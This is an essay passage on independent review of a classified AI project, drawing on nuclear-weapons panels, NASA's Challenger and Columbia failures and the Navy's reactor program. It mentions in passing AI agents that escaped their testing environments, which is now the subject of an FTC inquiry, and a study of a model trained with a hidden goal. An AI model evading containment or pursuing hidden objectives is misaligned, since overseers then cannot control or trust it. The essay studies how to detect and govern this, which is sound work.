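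The executive branch grants nearly all clearances, so an agency may have some say over who reviews its work. Members of Congress are an exception because they need no clearance, although their staff do.

### The Drell panel

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to examine the safety of American nuclear weapons. John Foster had run the Livermore weapons laboratory and then the Pentagon's research, and Charles Townes had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. The panel's backgrounds made it hard to call them hostile to nuclear weapons or ignorant about them.

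The most urgent danger was that some of the weapons on American bombers might not be safe in an accident. Glenn Fowler, a vice president of the Sandia weapons laboratory, had warned the Atomic Energy Commission about this in November 1974. The Air Force kept loading one of these weapons, a short-range missile called SRAM-A, onto bombers that stood ready to take off. In September 1980 one such bomber burned for about three hours in North Dakota, and its weapons escaped the fire because the wind blew the flames away from them.

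By the spring of 1990, the directors of the weapons laboratories had told Congress about their concerns. In June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles removed from bombers on alert. The Drell panel reported six months later, so it deserves less credit for that decision than it sometimes gets. But the panel did tell the public that, according to new computer calculations, some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than experts had believed.

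The panel also criticized the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile, because it sits close to one of the missile's rocket motors and contains an explosive that is easier to set off than the newer kind. The Navy began loading the missile into the submarine before attaching the warheads, so that a crane no longer had to lift the two together. But the panel could only advise, and the Navy kept the old explosive because officials decided that a redesign would cost too much.

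An AI project could have a specialist who, like Glenn Fowler, gave a warning that has sat in a file for years. Trusted outsiders could help that person a great deal even if they discovered nothing new, but waiting 16 years to appoint them would be a mistake.

### Appointing and removing reviewers

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly academics, who have spent part of their summers since 1960 answering technical questions for the government, many of them secret. Its members elect their own successors. In 2002 a Pentagon research agency ended its contract after JASON refused to admit people the agency had chosen, and another Pentagon office took over the funding.

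In March 2019 the Pentagon told MITRE, the nonprofit that manages JASON, that it was ending the contract. The Pentagon said it no longer needed enough studies to justify one. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which wanted its own studies finished, stepped in, and Congress then told the Pentagon to arrange for this kind of research again. JASON was still working in 2024, when the National Science Foundation published its report on protecting research from foreign interference. It survived because it had several customers. A body that reviewed a single AI project would have only one, which might not want its reviews.

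Like reviewers on contract, reviewers confirmed by the Senate can lose their positions. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created after the September 11 attacks to check that counterterrorism programs respect people's rights. One member remained, too few for the board to issue reports as a body. In May a federal judge ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court later sided with the government. The board's statute doesn't expressly protect its members from dismissal. A statute for an AI review body could include that protection, though courts have become more willing to let presidents dismiss officials whom Congress tried to protect.

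A president can also weaken a board by leaving its seats empty, which attracts less attention. A 2007 law made the Privacy Board independent of the White House, but the board had no quorum until 2012. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board was down to two of its five members for part of 2025.

Inspectors general depend on the president too. In September 2025 a judge found that Trump had broken the law by dismissing several of them without giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but she did not order the government to reinstate them. An AI review body might last longer if party leaders in Congress or the National Academies filled some of its seats, since no single official could then leave all of them empty. Courts might object if those members could block government decisions, so this arrangement is better suited to a body that only advises.

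### Access to the work

The Safety Board's access allowed it to carry out an investigation at Hanford that a journalist or university researcher could not have done. In 2010 the engineer Walter Tamosaitis lost his position at a waste treatment plant under construction there after raising technical concerns. The board interviewed 45 witnesses, examined more than 30,000 pages of documents, and concluded in 2011 that managers at the plant were discouraging technical dissent. The Energy Department disputed parts of this at first, but its own later review found similar problems.

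In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which restricted this access. The order let officials withhold documents about decisions that were not yet final. It also left many less hazardous buildings outside the board's oversight and defined "the public" in a way that excluded workers on the site. The board objected that the order conflicted with its statute. In December 2019 Congress sided with the board and passed a law that guaranteed prompt access and covered the workers. The department revised its order in 2020, and in 2022 the two sides signed an agreement on how to work together.

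Congress responded firmly, but fixing the problem still took almost four years, which would be far too slow for an AI project. A law for AI reviewers would need to make the project hand over disputed documents before arguing about them.

Agencies have also resisted Congress. When Senate staff investigated the CIA's interrogation program, they used computers the CIA provided. In 2014, the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched the part of the system the Senate staff were using. Inspectors general can be blocked too. The defense secretary can stop an inspector general's audit for national security reasons, but must then tell Congress why.

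For AI, the timing of access matters at least as much as its breadth. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A state project might never release its models, so a review body that waited for a release might never see them.

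GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with three subjects: how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Reviewers would need close to an employee's access to study any of these, and compartmentalization could deny it even to cleared reviewers. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, adds that the government has no usable arrangements for clearing people and sharing secret data for model evaluations. She suspects these problems may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

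### Technical staff

Reviewers who can't do their own calculations have to trust the people they are reviewing. JASON's members could do their own, and in 2006 they examined the weapons laboratories' work on how long the plutonium cores of warheads last. They agreed with the laboratories that most types would last at least a century, compared with earlier official estimates of 45 to 60 years. The longer figure weakened the case for quickly building a large new factory, and the government published it without revealing how to build a bomb.

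Congress is less well equipped. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and most of its committees have few scientists. In November 2026 a senator proposed a select committee on AI while Senate Democrats were debating how to regulate the technology quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). A dedicated committee would have more time for AI than one that also handles trade or aviation, but without specialists it would mostly read the project's own summaries.

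AI could do some of the reading. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promises government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. The company argues, probably rightly, that small teams can't check by hand what AI systems do at machine speed. The overseers would keep control of their evidence and findings. But an overseer who used OpenAI's model to check OpenAI's work for the Pentagon might miss faults the two systems share. OpenAI says the tools will work with other companies' models where feasible, and an overseer would be wise to insist on it.

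### Advice, vetoes and publication

Congress is the only body in the table that can stop anything. The others rely on public embarrassment, which works only if their findings are published. The advisers who doubted the Fermi reactor faced the same limit until Congress made their reports public.

In January 2014 the Privacy Board reported on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and most members thought the program had no adequate legal basis. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. Edward Snowden's leaks, which had already exposed the program, and criticism from others also helped bring this about. But because the board's members were cleared to see the secret evidence, they could say with more authority than uncleared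 critics that it did not support the agency's claims.

An earlier version of the same board had far less freedom. In 2007, when it was still part of the White House, officials made more than 200 changes to its first report to Congress. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned, and Congress made the board independent that summer. Even Congress struggles to publish its own findings. The Senate's study of CIA interrogation runs to about 6,700 pages, but the public got a summary of roughly 500 after eight months of argument over redactions.

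A review body for AI could ask for much less than this and still be useful. It might be guaranteed the right to publish one sentence on whether it accepted the project's safety case, and to say how many members disagreed. Officials could have a fixed number of days to remove secrets from anything longer. Khan's suggestion for companies' redacted reports would also work here, with a complete copy going to someone independent who would settle disputes over what to remove.

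Whether reviewers should have a veto is a harder question. OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan contrasts this with Anthropic's plan, which would let the government block or reverse a deployment. A veto protects people only if the reviewers use it well, and it gives a president a much stronger reason to choose compliant reviewers. Reviewers who have approved a model may also be slow to admit later that they were wrong. The law could instead let reviewers impose a short pause that ends once the project's director answers their objection in writing to Congress.

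### Current proposals for AI

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both help set the standard for covered frontier models and apply it, with no outsider able to catch errors. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as third-party assessors. These centers are nonprofits that work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. Her candidates include centers run by MITRE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon.

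This is the most practical of the current plans for classified work. The centers already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve commercial cloud services for government use. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get covered models early. She accepts that another layer of assessment would take time, and it would have to fit within the order's 30 days.

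The plan makes the assessors independent of the labs but leaves them dependent on the Pentagon, which is a customer for the models. Another proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, praises the centers for their independence and for staying aligned with their sponsor's priorities. A center may manage both on an ordinary project, but the two would conflict if the sponsor badly wanted a model that the center thought unsafe. The Pentagon can easily end an arrangement of this kind, as it did in 2019 with MITRE's contract to manage JASON.

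*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would put federal examiners inside AI companies. It is unsigned, but its appeals to courage and to the safety of the American people read like the work of a politician's office. Within six months, several agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories. Examiners with full access to facilities and models would check during development that each model's safeguards matched its hazard level.

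The framework compares these examiners to the supervisors inside large banks and to the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories. It also calls for independent testing before the military uses AI in high-risk missions, and for penalties when contractors knowingly conceal serious risks. These measures would give reviewers much better access than they have now. But the framework does not explain who would choose the examiners, whether they could stop a training run, or what they could tell the public. It was also written for private companies. If the government owned the lab, federal examiners would be checking a federal project, and the Atomic Energy Commission's history gives reasons to doubt their independence.

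The bills before Congress differ on the same question. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verification organizations, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, the government would license these organizations and the largest developers would hire them (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Khan thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier labs to assess. That may be right for private labs, but it is a poor argument for letting the government assess its own labs.

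Private labs have begun to admit outsiders without a law requiring it. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to control their own reports, avoid other significant business with the labs, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for labs to admit several organizations and let them publish their disagreements. A classified project could meet most of these conditions, but it would have trouble meeting the letter's demand for openness about methods and findings, and following GovAI's recommendation of a detailed public report at least every three months.

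Outside evaluators may get less access than they were promised. Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access as an employee. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's agreements with its pledge because both were public, but they might not know about either on a secret project.

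### The inquiry into METR

On September 30, 2026, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed that the agency was investigating METR, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The inquiry concerns AI agents that escaped their testing environments. On October 14, the commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, and the commission planned to send more demands to outside AI organizations later, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

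Nothing public shows that the commission is punishing METR for its findings. It may simply want evidence from METR, which investigated one of the incidents. But a demand of that length is a much heavier burden for a small nonprofit than for OpenAI. The demand could also make labs more careful about what they show METR, since the government might later ask for METR's notes.

The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). He is therefore investigating one evaluator while helping oversee the labs' hiring of others.

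A cleared reviewer would be more exposed than METR is. Besides opening an inquiry, the government could end the reviewer's contract or withdraw their clearance. METR can at least defend itself by showing its work publicly.

### The chance of finding a flaw

Simple arithmetic shows what a project would gain and lose by replacing open scrutiny with a small panel. Suppose a safety case contains a subtle flaw, and 50 outsiders each have a 3 percent chance of spotting it. If they work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.97^50, or about 22 percent, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 78 percent.

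If three cleared reviewers each have a 20 percent chance of finding the flaw, the panel has a 49 percent chance. If better access raised each reviewer's chance to 50 percent, the panel's would rise to 88 percent. To match the 50 outsiders, each reviewer would need a chance of about 40 percent. These percentages are invented, but the comparison shows why a panel's access and staff matter so much.

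One experiment suggests that access can make a large difference to what reviewers find. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and all of them knew there was something to find. A classified project could test how well its reviewers detect flaws by planting some in the same way without warning them.

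The calculation also assumes that reviewers fail independently. But reviewers share training, methods and assumptions, so if one misses a flaw because the standard test can't detect it, the others will probably miss it too. The table varies how much their blind spots overlap while keeping each reviewer's average chance of missing a flaw the same.

| Reviewers | No shared blind spots | Nobody in the group can see 30% of flaws | Everyone misses exactly the same flaws |
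|---|---|---|---|
| 50 outsiders at 3% each | 78% | 62% | 3% |
| 3 cleared reviewers at 20% each | 49% | 44% | 20% |
| 3 cleared reviewers at 50% each | 88% | 68% | 50% |

In the last column, extra reviewers add nothing, so the large group loses the most. But a large group from many fields is unlikely to think that uniformly. A small cleared panel may come closer to doing so, because the people who can get clearances and understand the subject often know one another. For example, Drell was a leading member of JASON, which Townes had helped to set up.

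Outsiders have a different blind spot, because they can't see what the project keeps from them. If 60 percent of flaws were visible only in secret data, the 50 outsiders would find a flaw 39 percent of the time. They would be worst at spotting a model's odd behavior during training and best at spotting mistakes in a published test method.

A project could use both groups by publishing its methods for anyone to criticize and letting cleared reviewers examine the model and its results. If the two groups' blind spots were unrelated, 50 outsiders with a 3 percent chance each of finding the flaw and three cleared reviewers with a 20 percent chance each would together find it 89 percent of the time, slightly more often than the three best-informed reviewers would alone.

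## How risk culture changed at NASA

Even well-informed reviewers depend on a project's staff to notice warnings and act on them, and whether staff do so depends on the project's risk culture. NASA is a good case for studying how risk culture changes because it is a civilian agency that did most of its work openly, so official secrecy was rarely the reason its managers ignored warnings.

NASA also absorbed a whole technical team, as a government taking over an AI lab would. On July 1, 1960, the Army transferred to NASA the rocket team led by Wernher von Braun, who had developed the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany. More than 4,000 people changed employers without leaving Huntsville, Alabama, and their organization became NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Because they already worked for the government, their transfer is a better guide to what can happen to a team's habits after such a move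 than to whether private researchers would accept state employment.

### The habits of the early agency

In the Army, von Braun's engineers had designed rockets and built the first ones themselves before companies manufactured them, so they could tell when a contractor's work was poor. In his 1993 book *Inside NASA*, the political scientist Howard McCurdy described similar habits in the other groups that formed NASA. According to *ASK Bookshelf*, a review in NASA's ASK Magazine, the early agency valued hands-on work and expected its ambitious projects to fail sometimes. Engineers looked for what could go wrong, and they and their middle managers could voice warnings freely. Literal's summary of the book also lists extensive testing among the early agency's practices.

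These habits weakened as contractors took over more of the work. Even during the Apollo Moon program, most NASA engineers planned and supervised what companies built, and some resented that role, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*. After the Moon landings, budgets and staff limits fell. NASA let technical staff go and bought the same services under contract, which turned many of its scientists and engineers into contract administrators. McCurdy thought nothing had changed NASA's technical culture more than this reliance on contractors.

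He concluded that high-technology agencies inherently tend to decline under modern government. One agency's history can't establish that, and NASA's early culture was less safe than its reputation suggests. In January 1967, when NASA was still well funded, a fire during a ground test of Apollo 1 killed three astronauts.

### The booster seals

The space shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which Marshall managed and a company later called Morton Thiokol built. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol's design last of four. Officials chose it because it was the cheapest and they thought its faults would be easy to correct.

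NASA also saved money on testing. George Hardy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later said that the boosters had been tested too little and too mildly compared with the Saturn Moon rockets. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, he thought that testing so late in development had locked the agency into one design and cost more in the end.

Each booster consisted of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments in case hot gas got past a layer of putty. The designers did not expect the gas to touch the rings.

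| Date | What engineers found | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened where Thiokol had expected it to close | Thiokol kept the basic design |
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring on the second flight | Managers did not raise it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 1982 | The second O-ring might not work as a backup | NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup and kept flying |
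| Early 1984 | More O-ring damage on the tenth flight | NASA called the damage acceptable and calculated that it could not exceed 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, black soot had passed the main O-rings | NASA called the condition acceptable |
| April 1985 | An O-ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and had lost 0.171 inches | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row |

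In 1977, Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". He then drafted memos for his superior that warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". Marshall still had the expertise to find the flaw more than eight years before the accident, but its managers accepted the design, mainly because the test motors kept firing successfully.

### The night before the launch

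On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26 degrees Fahrenheit at Cape Canaveral for the shuttle Challenger's launch the next morning. No shuttle had flown with the rubber O-rings in its booster rocket joints colder than 53 degrees. Rubber hardens in the cold, and engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the rings would move too slowly to seal the joints. In a teleconference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53 degrees.

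Hardy, by then a senior engineering official at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who now managed the boosters, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. Some evidence supported him, since soot had also passed an O-ring on a flight at 75 degrees, and two laboratory tests suggested that a ring could seal at 30 degrees. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the damaged rings, said he could not quantify the danger.

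Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately but talked for about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued with photographs and a sketch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend the launch, and Boisjoly recalled no engineer speaking in favor of it.

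Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that a booster was ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could prove it, because most O-rings had survived earlier flights. Under the usual rule, having no flight data below 53 degrees would have been a reason to wait, but it favored launching once the burden of proof was on the engineers.

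Better use of the existing data would have helped the people on the call. They compared the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings and saw no clear pattern, but they left out the flights without damage. The full record showed damage on three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above and on all four at 63 or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

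Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died. Four top officials, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle program, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

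### The silent safety program

The Rogers Commission heard many hours of testimony before it realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The commission called this the "silent safety program".

NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of the 20 spent 25 percent of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10 percent. Marshall had its own safety staff, but their director reported to the official who oversaw hardware development, which gave the center the same conflict of duties as the Atomic Energy Commission.

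NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, after four test flights, and apparently decided that routine flights needed less checking. Marshall's safety staff shrank while the number of flights grew. In 1983 NASA also stopped requiring its centers to report most flight safety problems to the shuttle program's managers. Marshall's head of quality, Wiley Bunn, admitted that his office had the data on the O-rings but had never put it together. He said the trend would have been obvious if it had.

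### Normalization of deviance

Many readers of the commission's report concluded that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan suspected something similar when she began studying the accident, but in her 1996 book on the launch decision she blamed "mistake, not misconduct".

In *NASA Revisited* (2006), Vaughan describes how flying with damaged O-rings became routine through what she calls the normalization of deviance. An engineer finds something the design did not allow for, such as a burned O-ring. Colleagues find a plausible cause and calculate how much damage the part can stand. Managers formally accept the risk, and the shuttle comes back safely. The next time, everyone compares the damage with what they have already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed no damage.

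The process differs from ordinary carelessness because the people involved may follow their procedures closely. Each review produces a document showing that experts considered the problem, which makes the problem easier to accept the next time. NASA's early engineers expected failure and thought they should look for it, but by 1985 their successors were treating signs of failure as normal.

Richard Feynman, the physicist who had helped Oak Ridge during the war, served on the commission. He compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn can make the next one seem safer.

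Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which an organization's layers and specialties keep information from reaching people without anyone intending it. After the cold launch of January 1985, Thiokol produced an 18-page analysis that highlighted temperature as a concern. The version that reached NASA headquarters was a single page that did not mention temperature. An open agency can therefore lose a warning between two levels of management, much as the Manhattan Project lost one between Los Alamos and Oak Ridge.

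### Mistake or choice?

The philosopher Robert Allinson thought Vaughan had excused the people responsible. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), he argues that NASA's managers had alternatives at every stage. They could have bought a better booster, given the crew a means of escape, or kept their safety staff. They did not even tell the astronauts about the O-rings. Allinson objects to calling the result a mistake because he thinks the word makes a series of decisions sound like an accident.

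He borrows Feynman's argument against the claim that the O-rings had a safety margin of three because they could have lost three times as much material as they did. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. The design has failed, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

Allinson also insists that people who want to launch must always carry the burden of proof, since nobody can show that a flight is certain to fail. This seems right whether the managers were callous or sincerely mistaken.

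*Power to Explore* defends the managers. It says they studied the joints carefully, concluded that the joints were safe and told their superiors so. The account relies partly on the memories of people whose reputations were at stake, but it fits the many successful test firings.

Vaughan's explanation is more persuasive for the years before the accident. Dozens of people in two organizations accepted the damaged O-rings, and it is hard to believe they all knew they were risking a crew. Allinson is more persuasive about the evening before the launch. The engineers had objected explicitly, and the managers could have waited for a warmer day. A delay would have been embarrassing, but nothing about the mission required a launch that morning.

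A project could adopt two remedies, one for each reading of the accident. If the accident grew out of routine, someone outside that routine needs to decide what counts as a warning. If managers chose to take the risk, named people need to answer for such choices.

### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing at about 500 miles an hour. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. Columbia broke up over Texas, and all seven astronauts died.

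According to Vaughan, foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, although the original design did not allow for it. NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002, a piece of foam dented a booster, and managers decided this was no reason to delay the next launch. They were trying to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and some had a screensaver that counted down to the date.

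Launch cameras had recorded foam striking Columbia, and engineers asked for military satellite pictures while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers refused because they had concluded, without adequate data, that the foam could not endanger the flight. As in 1986, the engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, but without the pictures that might have shown it. Investigators later judged that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have rescued the crew if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

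The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that organizational failures at NASA contributed to the loss of both Challenger and Columbia. In Columbia's case, it considered the program's management "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". NASA had created a stronger safety office at headquarters after Challenger, but the programs still funded many of the safety staff who checked them. The shuttle's workforce, including contractors, had shrunk by about 40 percent since 1993. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's list of deeper causes, which includes years of tight resources, schedule pressure, and the long-standing habit of treating an experimental vehicle as operational.

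### An independent technical authority

The board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would control the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this group could grant waivers, so Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint under such a system. The group would also decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The idea drew partly on Navy programs that the board considered models.

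In 2004 and 2005, NASA set up a system of technical authority separate from project managers. The chief engineer held the authority and delegated it to senior specialists, known as warrant holders. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, soon replaced the warrants with a system that ran through the engineering departments of NASA's centers. This gave the decisions to people who knew the hardware, but it also moved those decisions closer to center directors, who want their projects to succeed. NASA's rules still give engineering, safety and medical officials authority separate from a project's managers and let them take disagreements up to the administrator.

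In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because they thought more foam could come off its tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, just as 24 shuttle flights before Challenger didn't prove the O-rings were safe. The important difference from the Challenger launch in 1986 was that the objections reached the administrator, who took public responsibility for the decision.

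### The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

After the Apollo 1 fire, Congress also created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to give NASA outside advice on safety. By law the panel had at most nine members, up to four of them from NASA, and it could only advise. In 1984 it warned that the shuttle was not yet an operational system, and NASA's leaders ignored the warning. But the Rogers Commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the booster joints, and a few part-time advisers could easily miss one bad seal in such a complicated machine.

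In 2002 the panel warned that the shuttle would become less safe without more money. Broad and Hulse (2003) reported in *Experts fired after questioning safety* that NASA then removed five of the panel's nine members, along with two consultants. A sixth member, the retired admiral Bernard Kauderer, resigned in protest. Some of those removed thought NASA was suppressing criticism. The agency said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in younger members.

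After the Columbia accident, members of Congress called NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel ineffective, and the investigation board found that it lacked influence, according to CBS News. All the remaining members and consultants resigned in September 2003. According to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003), the panel's chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that the resignations would leave NASA and Congress free to reshape it. A Houston Chronicle story quoted by NASA Watch (2003) described another member, Art Zygielbaum, as frustrated that NASA was doing little to fix safety flaws on the space station.

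NASA appointed a new nine-member panel that November. In 2005 Congress required the panel to report every year to Congress as well as to the administrator. That made its warnings harder to suppress, though NASA could still reject its advice.

### Pressure under any owner

NASA had no shareholders and no competitor selling shuttle flights to its main customer, the US government. It still bought the cheapest booster, cut its safety staff and worked toward deadlines its leaders had promised to others. Managers at Thiokol, a private company, gave way to their customer, NASA. Public ownership of an AI lab would remove the pressure to please investors, but the staff would still have to defend a budget and deliver results to officials.

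An AI safety researcher who suspected a model was deceptive would probably be in Boisjoly's position, with a few worrying observations and no way to calculate the danger. If the project's rules required the researcher to prove the model unsafe, training would nearly always continue. The rules would have to assign the burden of proof before anyone had a deadline to meet.

NASA repeated its error despite an open inquiry, but that openness let other people find the pattern. The Rogers Commission held televised hearings and published its evidence, so Vaughan could use the same records to challenge its conclusions, and Allinson could use them to challenge hers. When Columbia broke up, reporters who knew her book saw the parallels within weeks. The investigation board hired her, and she wrote a chapter of its report. Public criticism also improved the board, whose first members all had government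 ties. It added five people after the press questioned its independence.

The board interviewed many NASA employees in confidence so that they could speak frankly, then published its findings. A classified AI project could do something similar with cleared investigators, provided that a law guaranteeing publication was in place before the first accident gave anyone a reason to suppress the findings.

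## Secret programmes that kept strong safety practice

The US Navy's record with nuclear reactors is the best evidence against the claim that classification ruins safety. The Navy classifies its detailed studies of how its reactors could fail and most of the technical rules for them. It had no known reactor accident over the same decades in which NASA, working mostly in the open, lost two shuttles.

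### How Naval Reactors works

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, started the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. It belongs to both the Navy and the Energy Department. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), it is responsible for every naval reactor from research and design to disposal. Its engineers therefore can't leave a bad design for another agency to deal with.

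President Reagan signed an order formalising this structure the day after Rickover retired in 1982, according to NR-HA's *History of Naval Reactors*, and Congress later made it law. The director is a four-star admiral with an eight-year term, which NASA (2003) described as the longest in the military. A director who expects to stay that long is likely to still be in charge when a shortcut goes wrong. Directors can leave early, though, as John Richardson did after three years to lead the Navy.

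NASA's study found about 380 people at headquarters, 300 of them engineers. Even the head of public communications had technical training. Contractors run the program's two design laboratories for a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they earn nothing extra by finishing early. The laboratories must send headquarters their recommendations without first asking what it wants to hear, and must include any dissenting views. A headquarters engineer then drafts a reply and sends it to every specialist whose work it affects, with a pink copy for the admiral. If the specialists can't agree, the objectors write a dissent and the admiral decides.

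The program's reactor safety section has no special veto. Every engineer is responsible for the safety of their own decisions, and shipyard staff can stop unsafe work. This arrangement probably works because the managers are reactor engineers and the section has no schedule or budget to defend. It would be weak in an organization run by people who did not understand reactors.

Staff also have to report small faults. By 1991 staff at the program's nine land-based test reactors had filed about 12,000 reports. Congress's auditors read more than 1,700 of them, which described problems such as blown fuses, loose wires and trainees' mistakes. The unit that reports a fault must say how it will prevent a repeat, and the report goes to other parts of the program so that they can prevent the same fault.

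### The reactor record

DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years* reports that the Navy's nuclear record covers 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years of operation. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) reports that Navy ships have traveled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, but reactor-years are a better measure of safety than miles because a reactor can also fail in port.

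If there were no accidents in 7,700 reactor-years, the chance of one is below about 1 in 2,600 per reactor each year, with 95 percent confidence. The Navy had 97 reactors in operation at the end of 2024, so even this record is consistent with an accident about every 26 years. The true rate is probably much lower, because the reactors have large safety margins, but the record alone can't prove it.

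The Navy also supplies most of the evidence for its own success. Program staff wrote the latest report on radiation exposure, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026), and the program's director approved it. When the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2003) praised Naval Reactors, it cited the program's own reports and NASA's study, which a Naval Reactors official had helped check for accuracy.

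Some outsiders have examined the program directly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee review new reactor designs. In the early 1990s, Congress's auditors spent 14 months examining the program's laboratories and sites with unrestricted access and found no significant deficiencies. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General published a later audit, *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities*, in 2016. A serious reactor accident would also be hard to hide from the crew's families and the foreign ports that American ships visit.

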